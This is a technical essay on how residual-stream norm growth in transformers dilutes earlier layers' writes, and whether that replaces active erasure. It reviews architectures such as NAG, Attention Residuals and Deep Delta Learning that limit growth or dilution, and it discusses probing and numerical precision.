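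Uniform dilution probably doesn't explain the sharp drop. The probes read the unnormalized stream, so a longer stream doesn't shrink the token information in it, and each layer's probe can adapt to the typical stream at that depth. But dilution could still contribute if the model makes especially large writes at the last token of a word, for instance to add facts about a named person. Those writes would interfere with a probe trained mostly on other positions. The model might also move the token information at these positions to a direction the probe doesn't read.

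The probe results can't distinguish between these possibilities, because Feucht and colleagues did not measure the projection ratio or look for a component that writes against the token. If the projection ratio on the token's original embedding stayed near 1 at the last position, the embedding would still be in the stream and the probes would have failed for another reason. If the ratio fell towards 0, cutting the path from the embedding to later components, as Janiak and colleagues did for L0H2, could show which component removed the embedding.

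## Whether dilution can take the place of erasure

The researchers who measured GPT2-XL's norms in 2023 proposed that exponential growth is useful because it gets rid of old information. Their argument has four steps:

1. The residual stream has limited room, so a model benefits from clearing information it no longer needs.
2. Normalization makes it hard to cancel an earlier write, because a component can't read the scale of the stream.
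3. It is easy to make each layer's writes about 4.5% longer than those of the layer before.
4. Growth therefore does the work of removal, by making old writes too small to matter.

They kept this argument separate from their experiments on the weights, which concern how the norm grows. They offered only a guess about why a model would learn to do this.

### Limited room in the stream

In Llama 3.1 70B, the layers in the second half affect the output but hardly depend on one another's writes. Csordás and colleagues infer that everything these layers need must be in the stream at the same time, which could make its width a bottleneck. Figliolia and Millidge suspect a similar bottleneck in their own models, which had between 18 and 40 layers but a fixed number of parameters. As depth increased, the stream narrowed from 1,408 dimensions to 928, and the gains from extra depth levelled off. Because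 depth and width changed together, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Delta Learning*, provide a more direct test. They built a transformer whose sublayers overwrite part of the stream instead of only adding to it. Each sublayer's output supplies a direction k of length 1. The model reads the unnormalized stream h along k and moves that reading towards a target v, which it computes separately:

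h′ = h + β(v − k·h)k

The target replaces the old reading when β = 1, and the stream stays the same when β = 0. They also trained write-only versions that leave out the term k·h, so the sublayer adds βvk regardless of what the stream already contains. They trained both versions with the usual stream of one value per dimension and with a larger stream of four values per dimension. The table gives the validation loss of 12-layer models with about 124 million parameters.

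| | One value per dimension | Four values per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | 2.8482 | 2.8329 |
| Write-only | 2.8608 | 2.8406 |
| Ordinary transformer | 2.8543 | – |

Extra storage lowered the loss with or without overwriting, which suggests that room in the stream is scarce. Overwriting lowered the loss by 0.0126 without the extra storage and by 0.0077 with it, which fits the idea that part of its benefit comes from freeing space. But each figure comes from a single training run, so a difference this small could be chance. The larger streams also had extra components for writing to and reading from them, which may account for some of the gain from extra storage.

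Limited room in the residual stream could also favour norm growth for a reason other than removing earlier writes. Later components work from more refined inputs, so they may improve the prediction more for the room they take up. Larger late writes would then give the most useful components the most room. Llama 3.1 70B doesn't obviously fit this proposal, since its late layers matter about as much for the output as its early ones but make smaller writes relative to the stream.

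### The difficulty of erasing

A component that reads only the normalized stream can use the stream's direction to predict its original norm. To measure how much the norm still varies once the direction is roughly known, Figliolia and Millidge sorted the streams at each layer of their standard models into 32,000 groups by direction and compared the norms within each group. The middle 80% of norms in a group typically ran from 72% to 130% of the group's mean in the most variable model, and from 81% to 121% in the least variable.

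If a component erased a write v using the group's mean scale, it would leave between −38% and 23% of v at these tokens in the most variable model, removing at least 62% of the write's size. Dilution at GPT2-XL's rate takes about 22 layers to achieve the same reduction. Some of the variation within a group may also be predictable from finer differences in direction. Normalization therefore makes exact erasure hard, but approximate erasure is feasible, and the erasing heads in GELU-4L are further evidence of this.

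Overwriting avoids the scale problem because it reads the unnormalized stream. Compared with an ordinary transformer, it lowered the loss by only 0.0061 in the 12-layer model and 0.0014 in a 24-layer one, less than we might expect if the scale problem were a serious obstacle. Ordinary transformers may already clear old information well enough, through dilution or approximate erasure, or clearing it may not matter much. The experiment also covers only part of what erasure could do, because a sublayer overwrites the direction it is writing to and can't remove an unrelated feature at the same time.

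The write-only model with one value per dimension did worse than the ordinary transformer, but this is weak evidence about dilution. The write-only model keeps β below 2 and v below 4, so no write can be longer than 8, while late sublayers in an ordinary transformer have no such limit.

### The price of longer writes

An increase of 4.5% per layer makes the writes 4.9 times as long over the 36 layers of steady growth in GPT2-XL. If this growth came entirely from scaling up one weight matrix per sublayer, the weight decay penalty on that matrix would be 24 times as large in the last of these layers as in the first. Normalization gains can produce the same growth with a smaller penalty. A gain vector in GPT2-XL has 1,600 entries, while the MLP input matrix that follows it has about 10 million, and training setups often exempt gains from weight decay.

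This exemption weakens one argument that growth is useful. If a model could lengthen its writes only by enlarging penalized weights, its doing so would suggest that growth lowers the prediction loss by more than it raises the penalty. But growth may persist without being useful if gains can lengthen the writes without adding to the penalty.

A larger stream norm weakens the training signal that reaches early writes through later sublayers. Since Norm(ch) = Norm(h), the derivative of Norm at ch is 1/c times its derivative at h. Once the norm has grown fivefold, a small change to an early write changes a later sublayer's input by only a fifth as much, and the training signal passing back through that sublayer shrinks by the same factor. For this reason, *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* describes the stream's magnitude as consequential in the backward pass.

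In the Llama 3.1 models, late writes shrink relative to the residual stream, so dilution would remove old information less and less effectively in the late layers.

### Selectivity, speed and exactness

Linear attention is a different kind of memory from the residual stream, but research on it has already compared fading with targeted removal. It replaces attention's growing record of past tokens with a memory of fixed size. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, plain linear attention loses accuracy because it can't overwrite stored information. Later designs added a forget gate, which lets each channel of the memory fade at its own rate, and a delta rule, which edits stored information in place. The Kimi team's version uses both.

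*Erase-then-Delta Attention* (2026) points out that fading alone can't selectively remove one outdated association from these memories before the model writes something elsewhere. Dilution is even less selective, since it shrinks every old write at a token position by the same factor. The comparison is loose, however, because a sequence memory may have to last for thousands of tokens, while the residual stream passes through only dozens of layers and may accumulate less outdated information.

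Dilution is also too slow to clear temporary results. At a growth factor of 1.045 per layer, a write still has 88% of its share three layers later. A single layer would need to add a write about ten times as long as the stream to reduce that share to 10% of its original value. An erasing component can remove most of a write in one sublayer.

Dilution takes fewer resources than erasure when there are many features to remove. In GPT2-XL, an MLP neuron that erases one feature uses 3,200 input and output weights, and erasing more features takes more neurons. An attention head can clear more directions at once, but only up to a limit. Lengthening later writes takes the same resources however many old features the stream contains, and no component has to detect those features.

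Dilution leaves more of an early write in the output than erasure does. Suppose the write would add 3 to a wrong token's logit if the stream had not grown. After the stream grows by a factor of 4.9, the write adds about 0.61, which still multiplies the odds of that token by 1.8. If a component had also erased the write to within 10%, at most 0.06 would remain, which changes the odds by about 6%. A model could avoid this leakage by keeping temporary information in directions that the unembedding ignores, but GPT-2 small has only about a dozen of these.

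### Keeping information that must last

Some early information remains useful until the end, and dilution shrinks it along with the rest. Researchers suggested in 2023 that a model could have a few circuits that amplify such information. A model that relied on dilution would then need circuits to keep features instead of circuits to remove them, which is an advantage only if most old information is disposable.

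Amplification cannot preserve everything, because shares of the stream are limited. If the writes are at right angles to one another, their squared shares add up to 1. Amplifying all of them by 4.5% per layer would lengthen the stream by 4.5% per layer and leave every share unchanged, so a model has to leave some features unamplified for the others to gain share.

The scale problem affects amplification too. An amplifying component writes (k/s) · v, where s is again the scale of the stream. To keep v's share constant while the norm grows by 4.5% per layer, k/s has to be 0.045 at each layer, so the weights must contain a prediction of s. Errors in this prediction do less damage here. If a token's scale is 25% larger than predicted at every layer, v grows by 3.6% per layer and keeps 73% of its share over 36 layers, compared with 21% without amplification.

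Amplifying a feature in the stream makes the most sense when many later components read it, since a single component can use larger input weights instead.

The enrichment neurons that Gerstner and Schütze found could offset dilution, but they are concentrated in earlier layers. If offsetting dilution were their function, we would expect them to be common in later layers, where early features have lost more of their share of the residual stream. Gerstner and Schütze propose that these neurons enrich the representations of concepts as a first step in recalling facts, which would explain their position without appealing to norm growth.

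### Locality between layers

If old writes fade, each layer should mostly read what recent layers wrote, which could simplify interpretability research. A head can read what a head in an earlier layer wrote, and the two then act together as a "virtual head". The number of possible combinations is enormous, but fading would rule out many of those between distant layers. The 2023 researchers offered this as speculation.

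At GPT2-XL's growth rate, dilution would have a weak effect. A write keeps at least half its share for 15 layers, and about two-thirds of the pairs of layers between 5 and 41 are within that distance of each other. Some layers of Llama 3.1 70B also have strong direct effects on distant ones. Dilution may make long-distance connections less common, but researchers can't assume they are absent.

### Growth as a by-product of addition

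Norm growth may not be a solution to any storage problem. Csordás and colleagues expect it simply because every sublayer adds to the stream. Figliolia and Millidge add that in a high-dimensional space, successive writes are unlikely to point against the stream consistently enough to prevent growth.

On this account, the stream grows first, and training then lengthens late writes so that late layers keep their influence on it. The longer writes cause more growth, which can become exponential even if no layer benefits from the removal of old information. The 2023 researchers favoured the opposite order, in which training lengthens the writes because a growing stream is useful. Both accounts predict larger effective weights in later layers, so the experiments on GPT2-XL's weights can't distinguish between them.

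Correlated writes would add to the growth without any increase in their length. If L writes of length 1 have a cosine of ρ with one another, the squared norm of their sum is

L + L(L − 1)ρ

For 48 writes, the norm is 6.9 if ρ is 0 and 16.5 if ρ is 0.1. Gahtan and colleagues found high similarity between layers in most of their 16 models. They ruled out the persistence of the initial stream and differences in write size, and attribute the similarity largely to correlated writes. Their measure compares how layers arrange whole passages relative to one another, so it doesn't give a value of ρ for this formula.

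The strongest support for the view that norm growth is a by-product comes from limiting it. Figliolia and Millidge's norm-agnostic design sharply reduces the growth and reached a lower training loss than a standard transformer at every depth they tested. If growth were essential for clearing earlier writes, we would expect the loss to rise. But the design also changes how strongly each layer writes at each token, which could make up for any benefit lost by limiting growth.

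The two accounts are partly compatible. Growth might begin as a by-product, and the model might then learn to depend on the dilution it causes. Because old writes would fade anyway, training would be less likely to produce components that erase them. The by-product account rules out only the claim that training produces the growth because dilution is useful.

### Observations that would separate the accounts

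If dilution replaces erasure, erasing components should be rarer in models and layers where the norm grows faster. Comparing growth with erasure directly would be misleading, because an erasing write usually reduces the stream's norm, so growth would be slower where there is more erasure whether or not dilution replaces it. Researchers would need to identify components that respond to an earlier write and cancel it, and then compare their number with the growth that the remaining writes cause.

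The existing evidence is only suggestive. In GELU-4L, where researchers found the clearest erasure, dilution would have little effect because, with the norm growing 4.5% per layer, a write loses only 16% of its share over four layers. In Llama 3.1 70B, the layers that write against the stream are mostly in the first half, where the norm also grows rapidly. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found opposing writes in the first half across model sizes. If these opposing writes are erasure, dilution occurs alongside erasure in those layers rather than replacing it.

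Researchers could also make erasure easier by giving each sublayer the logarithm of the stream's norm as an extra input. If models use dilution because their sublayers lack this information, adding it should lead to more erasing components and slower norm growth. The by-product account gives no reason to expect either change.

A third test would vary the stream's width at fixed depth. If growth serves to free up room, narrower streams should grow faster. Finding more components that amplify features would be less informative, because useful features must be amplified to withstand dilution whether or not the dilution has a purpose.

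Models with limited norm growth allow a further test. If norm growth normally dilutes earlier writes enough to replace erasure, these models should learn more erasing components than standard models of the same size, or retain more outdated information in their late layers.

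## Transformers built to limit norm growth or dilution

Several recent architectures limit norm growth or dilution, so they can be used to test whether transformers need either. But their designers mostly wanted late layers to have more influence, so they report losses and benchmark scores and rarely measure what happens to an earlier write in later layers.

### A bounded norm with the same dilution

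The simplest of these designs is in Beam, a 52-layer language model from the company Reflection. As *Beam Model Technical Report* explains, the model divides the sum of the first n writes by √n. It does this one sublayer at a time:

xₙ = √((n − 1)/n) · xₙ₋₁ + oₙ/√n

If the writes are orthogonal and equal in length, the norm of xₙ equals the length of a single write at any depth. But dividing by √n shortens every old write by the same factor as the stream, so each write has the same share as it would in an ordinary sum. The share of sublayer 10's write still falls from 32% when it joins the stream to 9.8% after all 104 sublayers.

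The division also leaves the model's predictions and the gradients with respect to its weights unchanged, apart from rounding and the small constant ε, because reads don't depend on the stream's scale. The benefit is numerical, since smaller values are easier to represent accurately.

It is just as easy to construct growth without dilution, since amplifying the whole stream leaves each write's share of it unchanged. Growth and dilution can therefore occur separately, and a bounded norm is not evidence that old writes have kept their strength. The hypothesis that growth replaces erasure has to be about the relative sizes of old and new writes.

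The projection ratio, which measures how much of a write remains in the stream, would fall in Beam even if no component opposed the write. For the write of sublayer 10, it would drop from 1 to √(10/104), or about 0.31, by the end. Researchers looking for erasure would have to undo the division by √n before interpreting the ratio.

If each pair of Beam's writes had a cosine of 0.1 instead of being at right angles, the final norm would be about 3.4 times the length of one write. Beam also normalizes each sublayer's output, so learned gains set the lengths of its writes. Because weight decay does not apply to these gains, training could still make late layers' writes longer than early ones, which would dilute the early writes faster.

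### LayerNorm Scaling

Sun and colleagues proposed LayerNorm Scaling along with their analysis of variance growth in pre-norm transformers. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DepthBench*, give its update for layer l as

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + F(Norm(hₗ₋₁)/√l)

where F is the attention or MLP sublayer. Dividing the normalized input by √l makes later writes shorter, at least before training changes the weights. If F is linear and equally strong at every layer, the writes have lengths proportional to 1/√l. With an embedding of length 1 and writes at right angles to the stream, the norm grows by only 27% between layers 5 and 41, compared with a factor of 2.6 for writes of constant length.

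Limiting growth in this way reduces the dilution of early writes. From layer 5 to layer 41, the layer-5 write's share of the stream falls only from 25% to 19%, whereas with constant writes it falls from 41% to 15%. But the layer-41 write starts with a share of 7% instead of 15%. In this simplified case, limiting growth weakens the late layers, which the method is meant to strengthen. Any strengthening would have to come from the weights the model learns.

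Training can also undo the scaling completely. If it makes the normalization gain of layer l √l times as large, the factor 1/√l cancels and the layer computes what an ordinary pre-norm layer would. LayerNorm Scaling therefore changes where training starts and which solutions it tends to find, but not which functions the model can represent. In ordinary models, the gains rise with depth, which is the direction of change that would cancel the scaling.

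Wang and colleagues compared ten architectures, including LayerNorm Scaling, at about 400 million parameters. They kept the number of parameters nearly constant as they added layers, so deeper models were narrower. LayerNorm Scaling needed a learning rate five times that of the standard pre-norm model. It gained no consistent benefit from extra depth, and its late layers had few strong effects on one another. These results give little support to the idea that a fixed reduction in norm growth makes late layers more useful.

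### The norm-agnostic residual network

Figliolia and Millidge at Zyphra designed the norm-agnostic residual network (NAG), which stores the direction and length of the stream separately. The stream is h = ρz, where z has a fixed norm of √d and ρ is the scale. The network stores z and the logarithm of ρ, and each sublayer reads only z.

The sublayer's output then goes through three steps. The network first removes the part that points along z, leaving only what is at right angles to the stream. It then rescales this remainder to norm √d, which gives a vector f̂. Finally, it multiplies f̂ by αm(z), where α is a learned number for each sublayer and m(z) is a learned function between 0 and 1 that lets the write be weaker for some tokens. The updated stream is

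h′ = ρ · (z + αm(z)f̂)

The write is multiplied by the stream's scale ρ, so it has the same effect on the stream's direction at any scale. Because the write is at right angles to z, the norm grows by a factor of exactly √(1 + α²m(z)²). The network has no final normalization, so a larger ρ at the end still makes its prediction more confident.

The right-angle rule prevents a sublayer from lengthening the stream just by repeating what is already there. This lengthening had made the early version of the design unstable.

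#### Erasure without predicting the scale

To erase an earlier write v, a component in an ordinary pre-norm transformer has to predict the stream's scale, ρ. In NAG, the component reads v as v/ρ and can output −v/ρ. The network then multiplies this output by ρ, which gives −v at every token, whatever the stream's scale.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the stream was (3, 4) and v was (3, 0). NAG does not allow the write (−3, 0) because it points partly against the stream. The write (−3, 2.25) is at right angles to the stream and also removes v, but it leaves (0, 6.25) instead of (0, 4), so the norm rises from 5 to 6.25. Because erasure lengthens the stream in NAG, a falling norm cannot be a sign of erasure there.

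The write must also have the right length. Removing v in this example requires αm(z) = 0.75, but if v were (1.5, 0), it would require 0.375. An ordinary component automatically outputs less when it reads less of v. NAG rescales the sublayer's output to a fixed length, so m(z) has to vary with the strength of v. It could learn to do this because it can detect particular directions in z. NAG removes the need to predict the stream's scale, but this added requirement makes erasure harder.

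Figliolia and Millidge report losses, norms, changes in direction, attention patterns and weight statistics, but no measurement that tracks a single write from the layer that makes it to a layer that might cancel it. The experiments therefore do not show whether NAG models contain more erasing components than ordinary transformers, which is one of the hypothesis's predictions.

#### Results and remaining growth

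They trained five pairs of models, with and without NAG, on 50 billion tokens each. Each model had about 900 million parameters and used 150 million of them per token. NAG reduced training loss most in the deepest pair, which had 40 layers. In the 22-layer pair, it lowered the loss from 2.355 to 2.337. The table gives accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations of short passages.

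| Layers | Standard model | NAG |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 50.8% | 51.7% |
| 22 | 51.3% | 52.6% |
| 28 | 51.4% | 53.3% |
| 34 | 51.6% | 53.0% |
| 40 | 51.5% | 53.4% |

The gain was small but consistent. Results on the other six benchmarks were mixed, and in the three deepest pairs the standard model did better on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions.

In the 18-layer models, the norm was about 120 times smaller with NAG. This doesn't mean it grew 120 times less, because the two models can start with embeddings of different lengths. NAG also gives the final norm a new function, so training may change its size for reasons unrelated to storage.

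NAG's stream still grows, probably by about the same factor in each sublayer, because the average value of αm(z) after training was about the same at every depth. The growth factor is √(1 + α²m(z)²), so if αm(z) were 0.3 in every sublayer, the stream would grow by 4.4% per sublayer. An early write would then lose the same fraction of its share each time, as it does under exponential growth in an ordinary transformer.

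NAG therefore counteracts only one of the two kinds of dilution. Late writes no longer become a smaller part of the sum, but early writes still fade. The lower loss is evidence that transformers don't need uncontrolled growth, but it doesn't show whether they benefit from the fading of old writes.

The improvement may also have causes unrelated to norm growth. The function m(z) lets a sublayer contribute almost nothing when it has nothing useful to add. In such cases, heads in ordinary transformers often attend mostly to the first token. This pattern largely disappeared in the 22-layer NAG model, which suggests that the model uses m(z) instead.

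### Attention Residuals

Chen and colleagues address dilution more directly with Attention Residuals. Instead of reading one running sum, each sublayer reads a weighted average of the embedding and all earlier writes. In the notation used here, the formula in *Depth Memory* is

aₜ = Σᵢ αₜ,ᵢ oᵢ, with αₜ,ᵢ = exp(qₜ · RMSNorm(oᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(qₜ · RMSNorm(oⱼ))

The vector qₜ is a learned query for sublayer t, and the sublayer normalizes aₜ before using it. All tokens share the same query, but the weights can differ between tokens because the writes do. This attention runs over depth at a single token position, in addition to the usual attention over the text.

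The weights are positive and add up to 1, so aₜ can't be longer than the longest write, and its norm doesn't grow merely because there are more layers. A sublayer can also weight some earlier writes more heavily than others. For example, if 42 orthogonal writes of equal length have equal weights, each weighted write is 15% as long as aₜ. If the query raises one write's score by 2 and the other scores stay the same, that write's figure rises to 76%. Lowering the score by 2 instead reduces it to 2%.

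This reduction differs from dilution because it can single out one write, and from active erasure because nothing subtracts that write, so the next sublayer can give it a large weight again. The weight applies to the whole write, so a sublayer can't use it to drop one feature and keep another, as it could with erasure.

The queries start at zero, so all the weights are equal at first. The average then points in the same direction as an ordinary sum, and normalization removes the difference in length. The model therefore initially reads earlier writes as a pre-norm transformer does, with all writes weighted equally. Training could keep the weights equal if that worked best.

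#### Results and later use

Full Attention Residuals have to keep every write in memory. Chen and colleagues reduce this memory use with a block version, which adds up the writes within each block as usual and applies the learned weights only to the block sums. Their large experiments used about eight blocks. They reported an overhead of about 4% in training and 2% in inference.

The Kimi Team trained two models on 1.4 trillion tokens, each with 48 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. One had ordinary residual connections and the other used the block version, which matched or outperformed the ordinary model on every reported benchmark. According to the team's results summary, the score rose from 73.5 to 74.6 on MMLU and from 36.9 to 44.4 on GPQA-Diamond. GPQA-Diamond is a small set of difficult science questions, so chance can shift the score by several points.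 In smaller experiments, the block version reached the loss of an ordinary model trained with 1.25 times as much compute. The layers' output magnitudes also became more even across depth.

Other models have since adopted the design. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that the block version lowered the loss by about 0.017 in tests on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, and raised accuracy on the math test GSM8K by 4.9 points. Moonshot uses Attention Residuals in its Kimi K3 model. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports the company's claim that training was about 2.5 times as efficient as for the previous model. That figure also includes the effects of changes to attention, data and the training recipe, so it is weak evidence for the effect of the residual connections.

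#### Depth and storage

Wang and colleagues found that architectures differed much more in how well they used extra depth. The table compares the standard pre-norm design with full Attention Residuals and hyper-connections, a design that keeps four parallel residual streams and learns how to mix them. The last two columns cover pairs of layers in the last three quarters of the 32-layer models. An effect counts as strong if skipping one layer changes a later layer's write by more than 45% of its length. A pair counts as sensitive to order if swapping its two layers changes the loss by more than 15%.

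| | Loss, 16 layers | Loss, 32 layers | Pairs with a strong effect | Pairs sensitive to order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pre-norm | 2.759 | 2.782 | 1% | 8% |
| Full Attention Residuals | 2.751 | 2.718 | 16% | 46% |
| Hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 | 7% | 35% |

The advantage continued up to 70 layers, although those models had only 640 dimensions, compared with 1,216 in the 16-layer models. One possible reason is that the 70-layer model with full Attention Residuals keeps 141 separate vectors for each token, and hyper-connections keep four streams, so neither has to fit everything into one narrow sum. This explanation fits the first step of the argument for dilution, that room in an ordinary stream is scarce.

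A variant of hyper-connections supports this reading. It constrains the mixing weights to make training more stable, but loses the consistent benefit from depth. Wang and colleagues measured how many independent directions survive repeated mixing of its four streams. They found an effective number of about 1.4 to 1.7, compared with 2.5 to 2.8 in the original design, so the constrained version has four streams but much less distinct storage. The evidence is correlational, because the constraint also changes how layers read and write.

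Unlike the full version, the block version of Attention Residuals stopped improving with depth. Its loss was lowest at 20 layers (2.715) and rose to 2.730 at 32 layers, though both values are below those of the ordinary model. In the first eight layers of the 32-layer model, the weight on the running sum was close to zero, so these layers kept taking the embedding as input instead of building on one another. Wang and colleagues consider this a likely reason the improvement stops. The layers' writes still enter the block sum, however, so later layers can use them.

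#### Which old writes the model uses

The learned weights are visible but do not directly show which writes matter. Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, tested this on a 28-layer, 0.6-billion-parameter model that used the block version. Each of 200 prompts listed several key-value pairs and asked for the value of one key. Javadov set the weights on one group of sources to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer.

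Removing the embedding lowered the log-probability by 7.25 and accuracy from 54% to 23.5%, about chance with four options. Removing the running sum of the current block lowered the log-probability by 4.17, and removing the older blocks lowered it by 1.80. Removing the most recently completed block lowered it by only 0.08, even though that block received about 9% of the weight.

The embedding mattered almost entirely to MLPs in the first third of the network, while the older blocks mattered mainly to attention in the last third. Late layers in this model therefore depend on some old information but make little direct use of the embedding. In an ordinary transformer, dilution would shrink the contributions of the embedding and the older blocks together.

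Javadov points out that the experiment tests whether the model relies on a pathway, not whether the embedding's contents are gone by the late layers. Earlier layers may have copied those contents into their own writes, in which case removing the original would do little harm. The experiment also covers one small model on an artificial task.

#### Access to old writes while the stream grows

In *Delta Attention Residuals*, Luo, Cai and Hu (2026) found that their own implementation of Attention Residuals performed worse than an ordinary transformer. Its perplexity was 31.76 compared with 29.70 at about 1 billion parameters, and 18.58 compared with 17.43 at 7.6 billion. Their implementation computes weights over running sums of the stream, whereas the formula above uses individual writes. Neighbouring sums are nearly the same, so weighting one over another makes little difference. The result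 therefore doesn't contradict the gains that Chen and colleagues found.

Luo and colleagues propose an alternative that is more relevant to the purpose of norm growth. It keeps the ordinary residual stream, with all its additions, and gives each sublayer a weighted average of earlier changes as an extra input. These changes can come from single sublayers or from whole blocks. The block form reached a perplexity of 29.19 in the smaller model and 16.00 in the larger one, both better than the ordinary transformer. The training runs were short, with about 1.3 billion tokens for the larger model.

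This design doesn't limit the growth of the stream's norm, so its gains suggest that better access to old writes can help even without such a limit. Some of the benefit of the original Attention Residuals may also come from better access, in which case that benefit would be weak evidence that growth itself is harmful.

### Bounded streams and stable training

The original post-norm transformer also has a bounded stream and dilutes old writes. If each write is half as long as the stream and at right angles to it, normalizing the sum shortens every old write by about 11%, and only a third of its length remains after ten sublayers.

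In Li and colleagues' training experiments, post-norm did worse than pre-norm. At a low learning rate, a 1.3-billion-parameter post-norm model had a perplexity of 12.61, compared with 11.21 for pre-norm. At a higher rate, the post-norm model failed to train. Post-norm's repeated normalization also affects the gradients that pass back through the main stream, which can make training unstable whatever happens to old information, so these results are not evidence that norm growth is useful.

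SiameseNorm keeps two streams. Both receive the same writes, but the model normalizes one of them after every addition and lets the other grow. Each sublayer reads the sum of the normalized stream and a normalized copy of the growing one. At the higher learning rate, SiameseNorm reached a perplexity of 10.43, compared with 10.84 for pre-norm. In a longer run with 350 billion tokens, it reached 9.42, compared with 9.67. Like the design of Luo and colleagues, it improves on an ordinary transformer while keeping a growing stream. It also suggests that an unnormalized stream helps keep training stable, which would be a reason to tolerate growth even if dilution had no use.

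### Residual connections with an erase step

Deep Delta Learning is the closest test of erasure among these designs, because overwriting is part of its residual connection. As described earlier, a sublayer reads the stream h along a direction k of length 1 and moves this reading towards a new value v. When it replaces the reading completely, the norm changes according to

‖h′‖² = ‖h‖² − (k · h)² + v²

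The norm rises if the new value is larger than the old reading and falls if it is smaller. Overwriting therefore lets the model reuse a direction repeatedly without adding to the norm.

The small improvements in loss with this design show that an erase step can help, but they don't show what would otherwise have happened to old information. Comparing the lengths of the writes would be more informative. If ordinary transformers lengthen their late writes in order to dilute old ones, the new values v should grow less with depth in a model that can overwrite than in the write-only version. Comparing the norms of the two streams would not be enough, because overwriting slows norm growth even if the values are the same.

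Hyper-connections also allow a form of removal, since their mixing weights can be negative. A layer can shrink one stream or subtract part of it from another. Both operations act on a whole stream, so they are less selective than removing a single direction, but unlike dilution they can treat streams differently.

### What better scores imply about ordinary transformers

In an ordinary transformer, a late layer can't gain influence over the stream's direction without reducing the influence of earlier writes. Late writes with larger norms could therefore be useful because they weaken old information or because they strengthen new information, and the resulting stream would be the same. We can't determine which from a change in loss.

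Attention Residuals' better scores are compatible with dilution being either a crude way of forgetting or only an unwanted effect of addition. Letting a model choose which writes to use should help in the first case by making forgetting more selective, and in the second by reversing the dilution. NAG's results are similarly ambiguous, because it strengthens late layers while early writes continue to fade.

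The modified architectures count against two stronger claims: that a transformer needs a residual stream with a large norm to work well, and that uniform dilution is the best way to handle old writes. Beam's division by √n rules out the first claim for the forward pass, because it changes only the norm. The evidence against the second comes from Attention Residuals, which start with equal weights but learn unequal ones and reach a lower loss in most of the experiments.

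Neither result rules out that existing models use dilution. The modified models learned all their weights with a different residual connection, so they may have found other ways to do what dilution does in GPT2-XL. Testing whether GPT2-XL depends on dilution would require keeping its earlier writes at full strength in selected late layers and checking whether outdated information then interferes with the output.

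Attention Residuals and related designs could still help separate the two purposes of longer writes, because each layer weights earlier writes separately, so one layer can ignore an early write that another uses in full. If most old information were disposable, removing late layers' access to early writes should do little harm. Javadov's results were mixed, since late attention needed the older blocks but hardly any late sublayer needed the embedding. Repeating the experiment on the full version, with ordinary text and one write removed at a time, would show how much of the early layers' output late layers can do without.

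## Reading early-layer features late in the network

An early feature can remain available late in the network in several senses: researchers may be able to decode it from the late stream, late layers may respond to it, or it may change the output directly through the final normalization and the unembedding. None of these implies the others. A write in a direction to which the unembedding is insensitive can influence later layers while barely changing the logits directly. A write from the last sublayer can change the logits but has no later layers to influence. A classifier can also decode information that the model doesn't use.

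Dilution weakens an early feature's effect on late layers and on the output unless larger weights make up for it. This dilution affects decoding much less, because researchers can choose the decoding weights.

### What a trained probe can recover

Let w be the weights of a linear probe. If the feature contributes v and everything else in the stream adds up to R, a probe on the normalized stream gets

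(w · v + w · R)/s

where s is the scale of the stream. Suppose s grew fivefold while v and R stayed the same. Multiplying w by five would restore the original output exactly, so the probe would be as accurate as before.

In a real model, s grows because later writes add to R, and these can interfere with v. In the earlier example, the write has norm 5 and the stream has 1,600 dimensions. If the other contents point in random directions, their interference with a probe that reads along v is about 2.5 when the stream's norm is 100 and 10.8 when it is 432. If the feature is also present half the time and the interference follows a normal distribution, the probe is right 84% of the time at the smaller norm and 59% of the time at the larger one.

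Training can recover much of this loss, because the probe doesn't have to read along v. If the later writes occupy only 400 of the 1,600 dimensions, the probe can ignore those dimensions. It then keeps about 87% of the length of v on average, avoids the new interference and is right 81% of the time. So if a well-trained probe fails at a late layer, the feature's small share of the residual stream isn't enough to explain the failure. Later writes may interfere in every direction the probe could use, or the model may have erased the feature or changed it into a form a linear probe can't read.

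Probe training can also make a diluted feature look lost. Many set-ups penalize large probe weights. If the norm grows fivefold, the probe needs weights five times as large to produce the same output, which multiplies a squared penalty by 25. A penalty that works well at an early layer can therefore stop a late probe from finding the feature, so researchers should tune the penalty separately at each layer.

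### Rounding error

Computers store the stream with limited precision, so a small enough write could disappear in rounding. Large models often run in bfloat16, a number format with 8 significant bits. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 1/128 apart, so adding less than 1/256 to a coordinate of 1 leaves it unchanged.

The norm grows by a factor of 1.045 per layer, or 8.3 over 48 layers, which uses about 3 of the 8 available bits of precision. A write that was initially as long as the stream would still be well within that precision. Using all 8 bits would take 256-fold growth, or about 126 layers.

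A smaller write that starts with a 5% share of the stream's norm ends with 0.6%, which in a typical coordinate is about the size of one rounding step. But a probe combines all 1,600 coordinates, and their rounding errors are mostly unrelated. If the errors are independent, those from all 96 additions come to only about 0.02% of the norm along any one direction, about a thirtieth of the write's size. Interference from other features is a far greater obstacle to decoding, at about 2.5% of the norm.

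Massive activations are an exception, but they reduce precision only in the coordinates where they occur. At a value of 3,000, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 16 apart, so rounding can erase any addition smaller than 8.

### Hiding old writes from later layers

One experiment tested how much GPT2-XL itself relies on old writes. Each sublayer received the actual outputs of only the last k layers, with averages in place of older outputs. With a very small k, the model's loss was nearly 9. Assigning equal probability to every token in its 50,257-token vocabulary would give a loss of 10.8, so the model had lost most of its ability to predict text. As k increased, the loss fell smoothly towards the intact model's 3.14, most steeply between k = 10 and k = 25.

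At GPT2-XL's growth rate, the norm of the stream 10 layers earlier is 64% of the current norm, and the norm 25 layers earlier is 33%. In the steep part of the curve, dilution has therefore weakened the writes but not made them negligible. The gradual decline also fits dilution, which has no sharp cutoff. The same experiment on GPT-2 small was uninformative because the model has too few layers.

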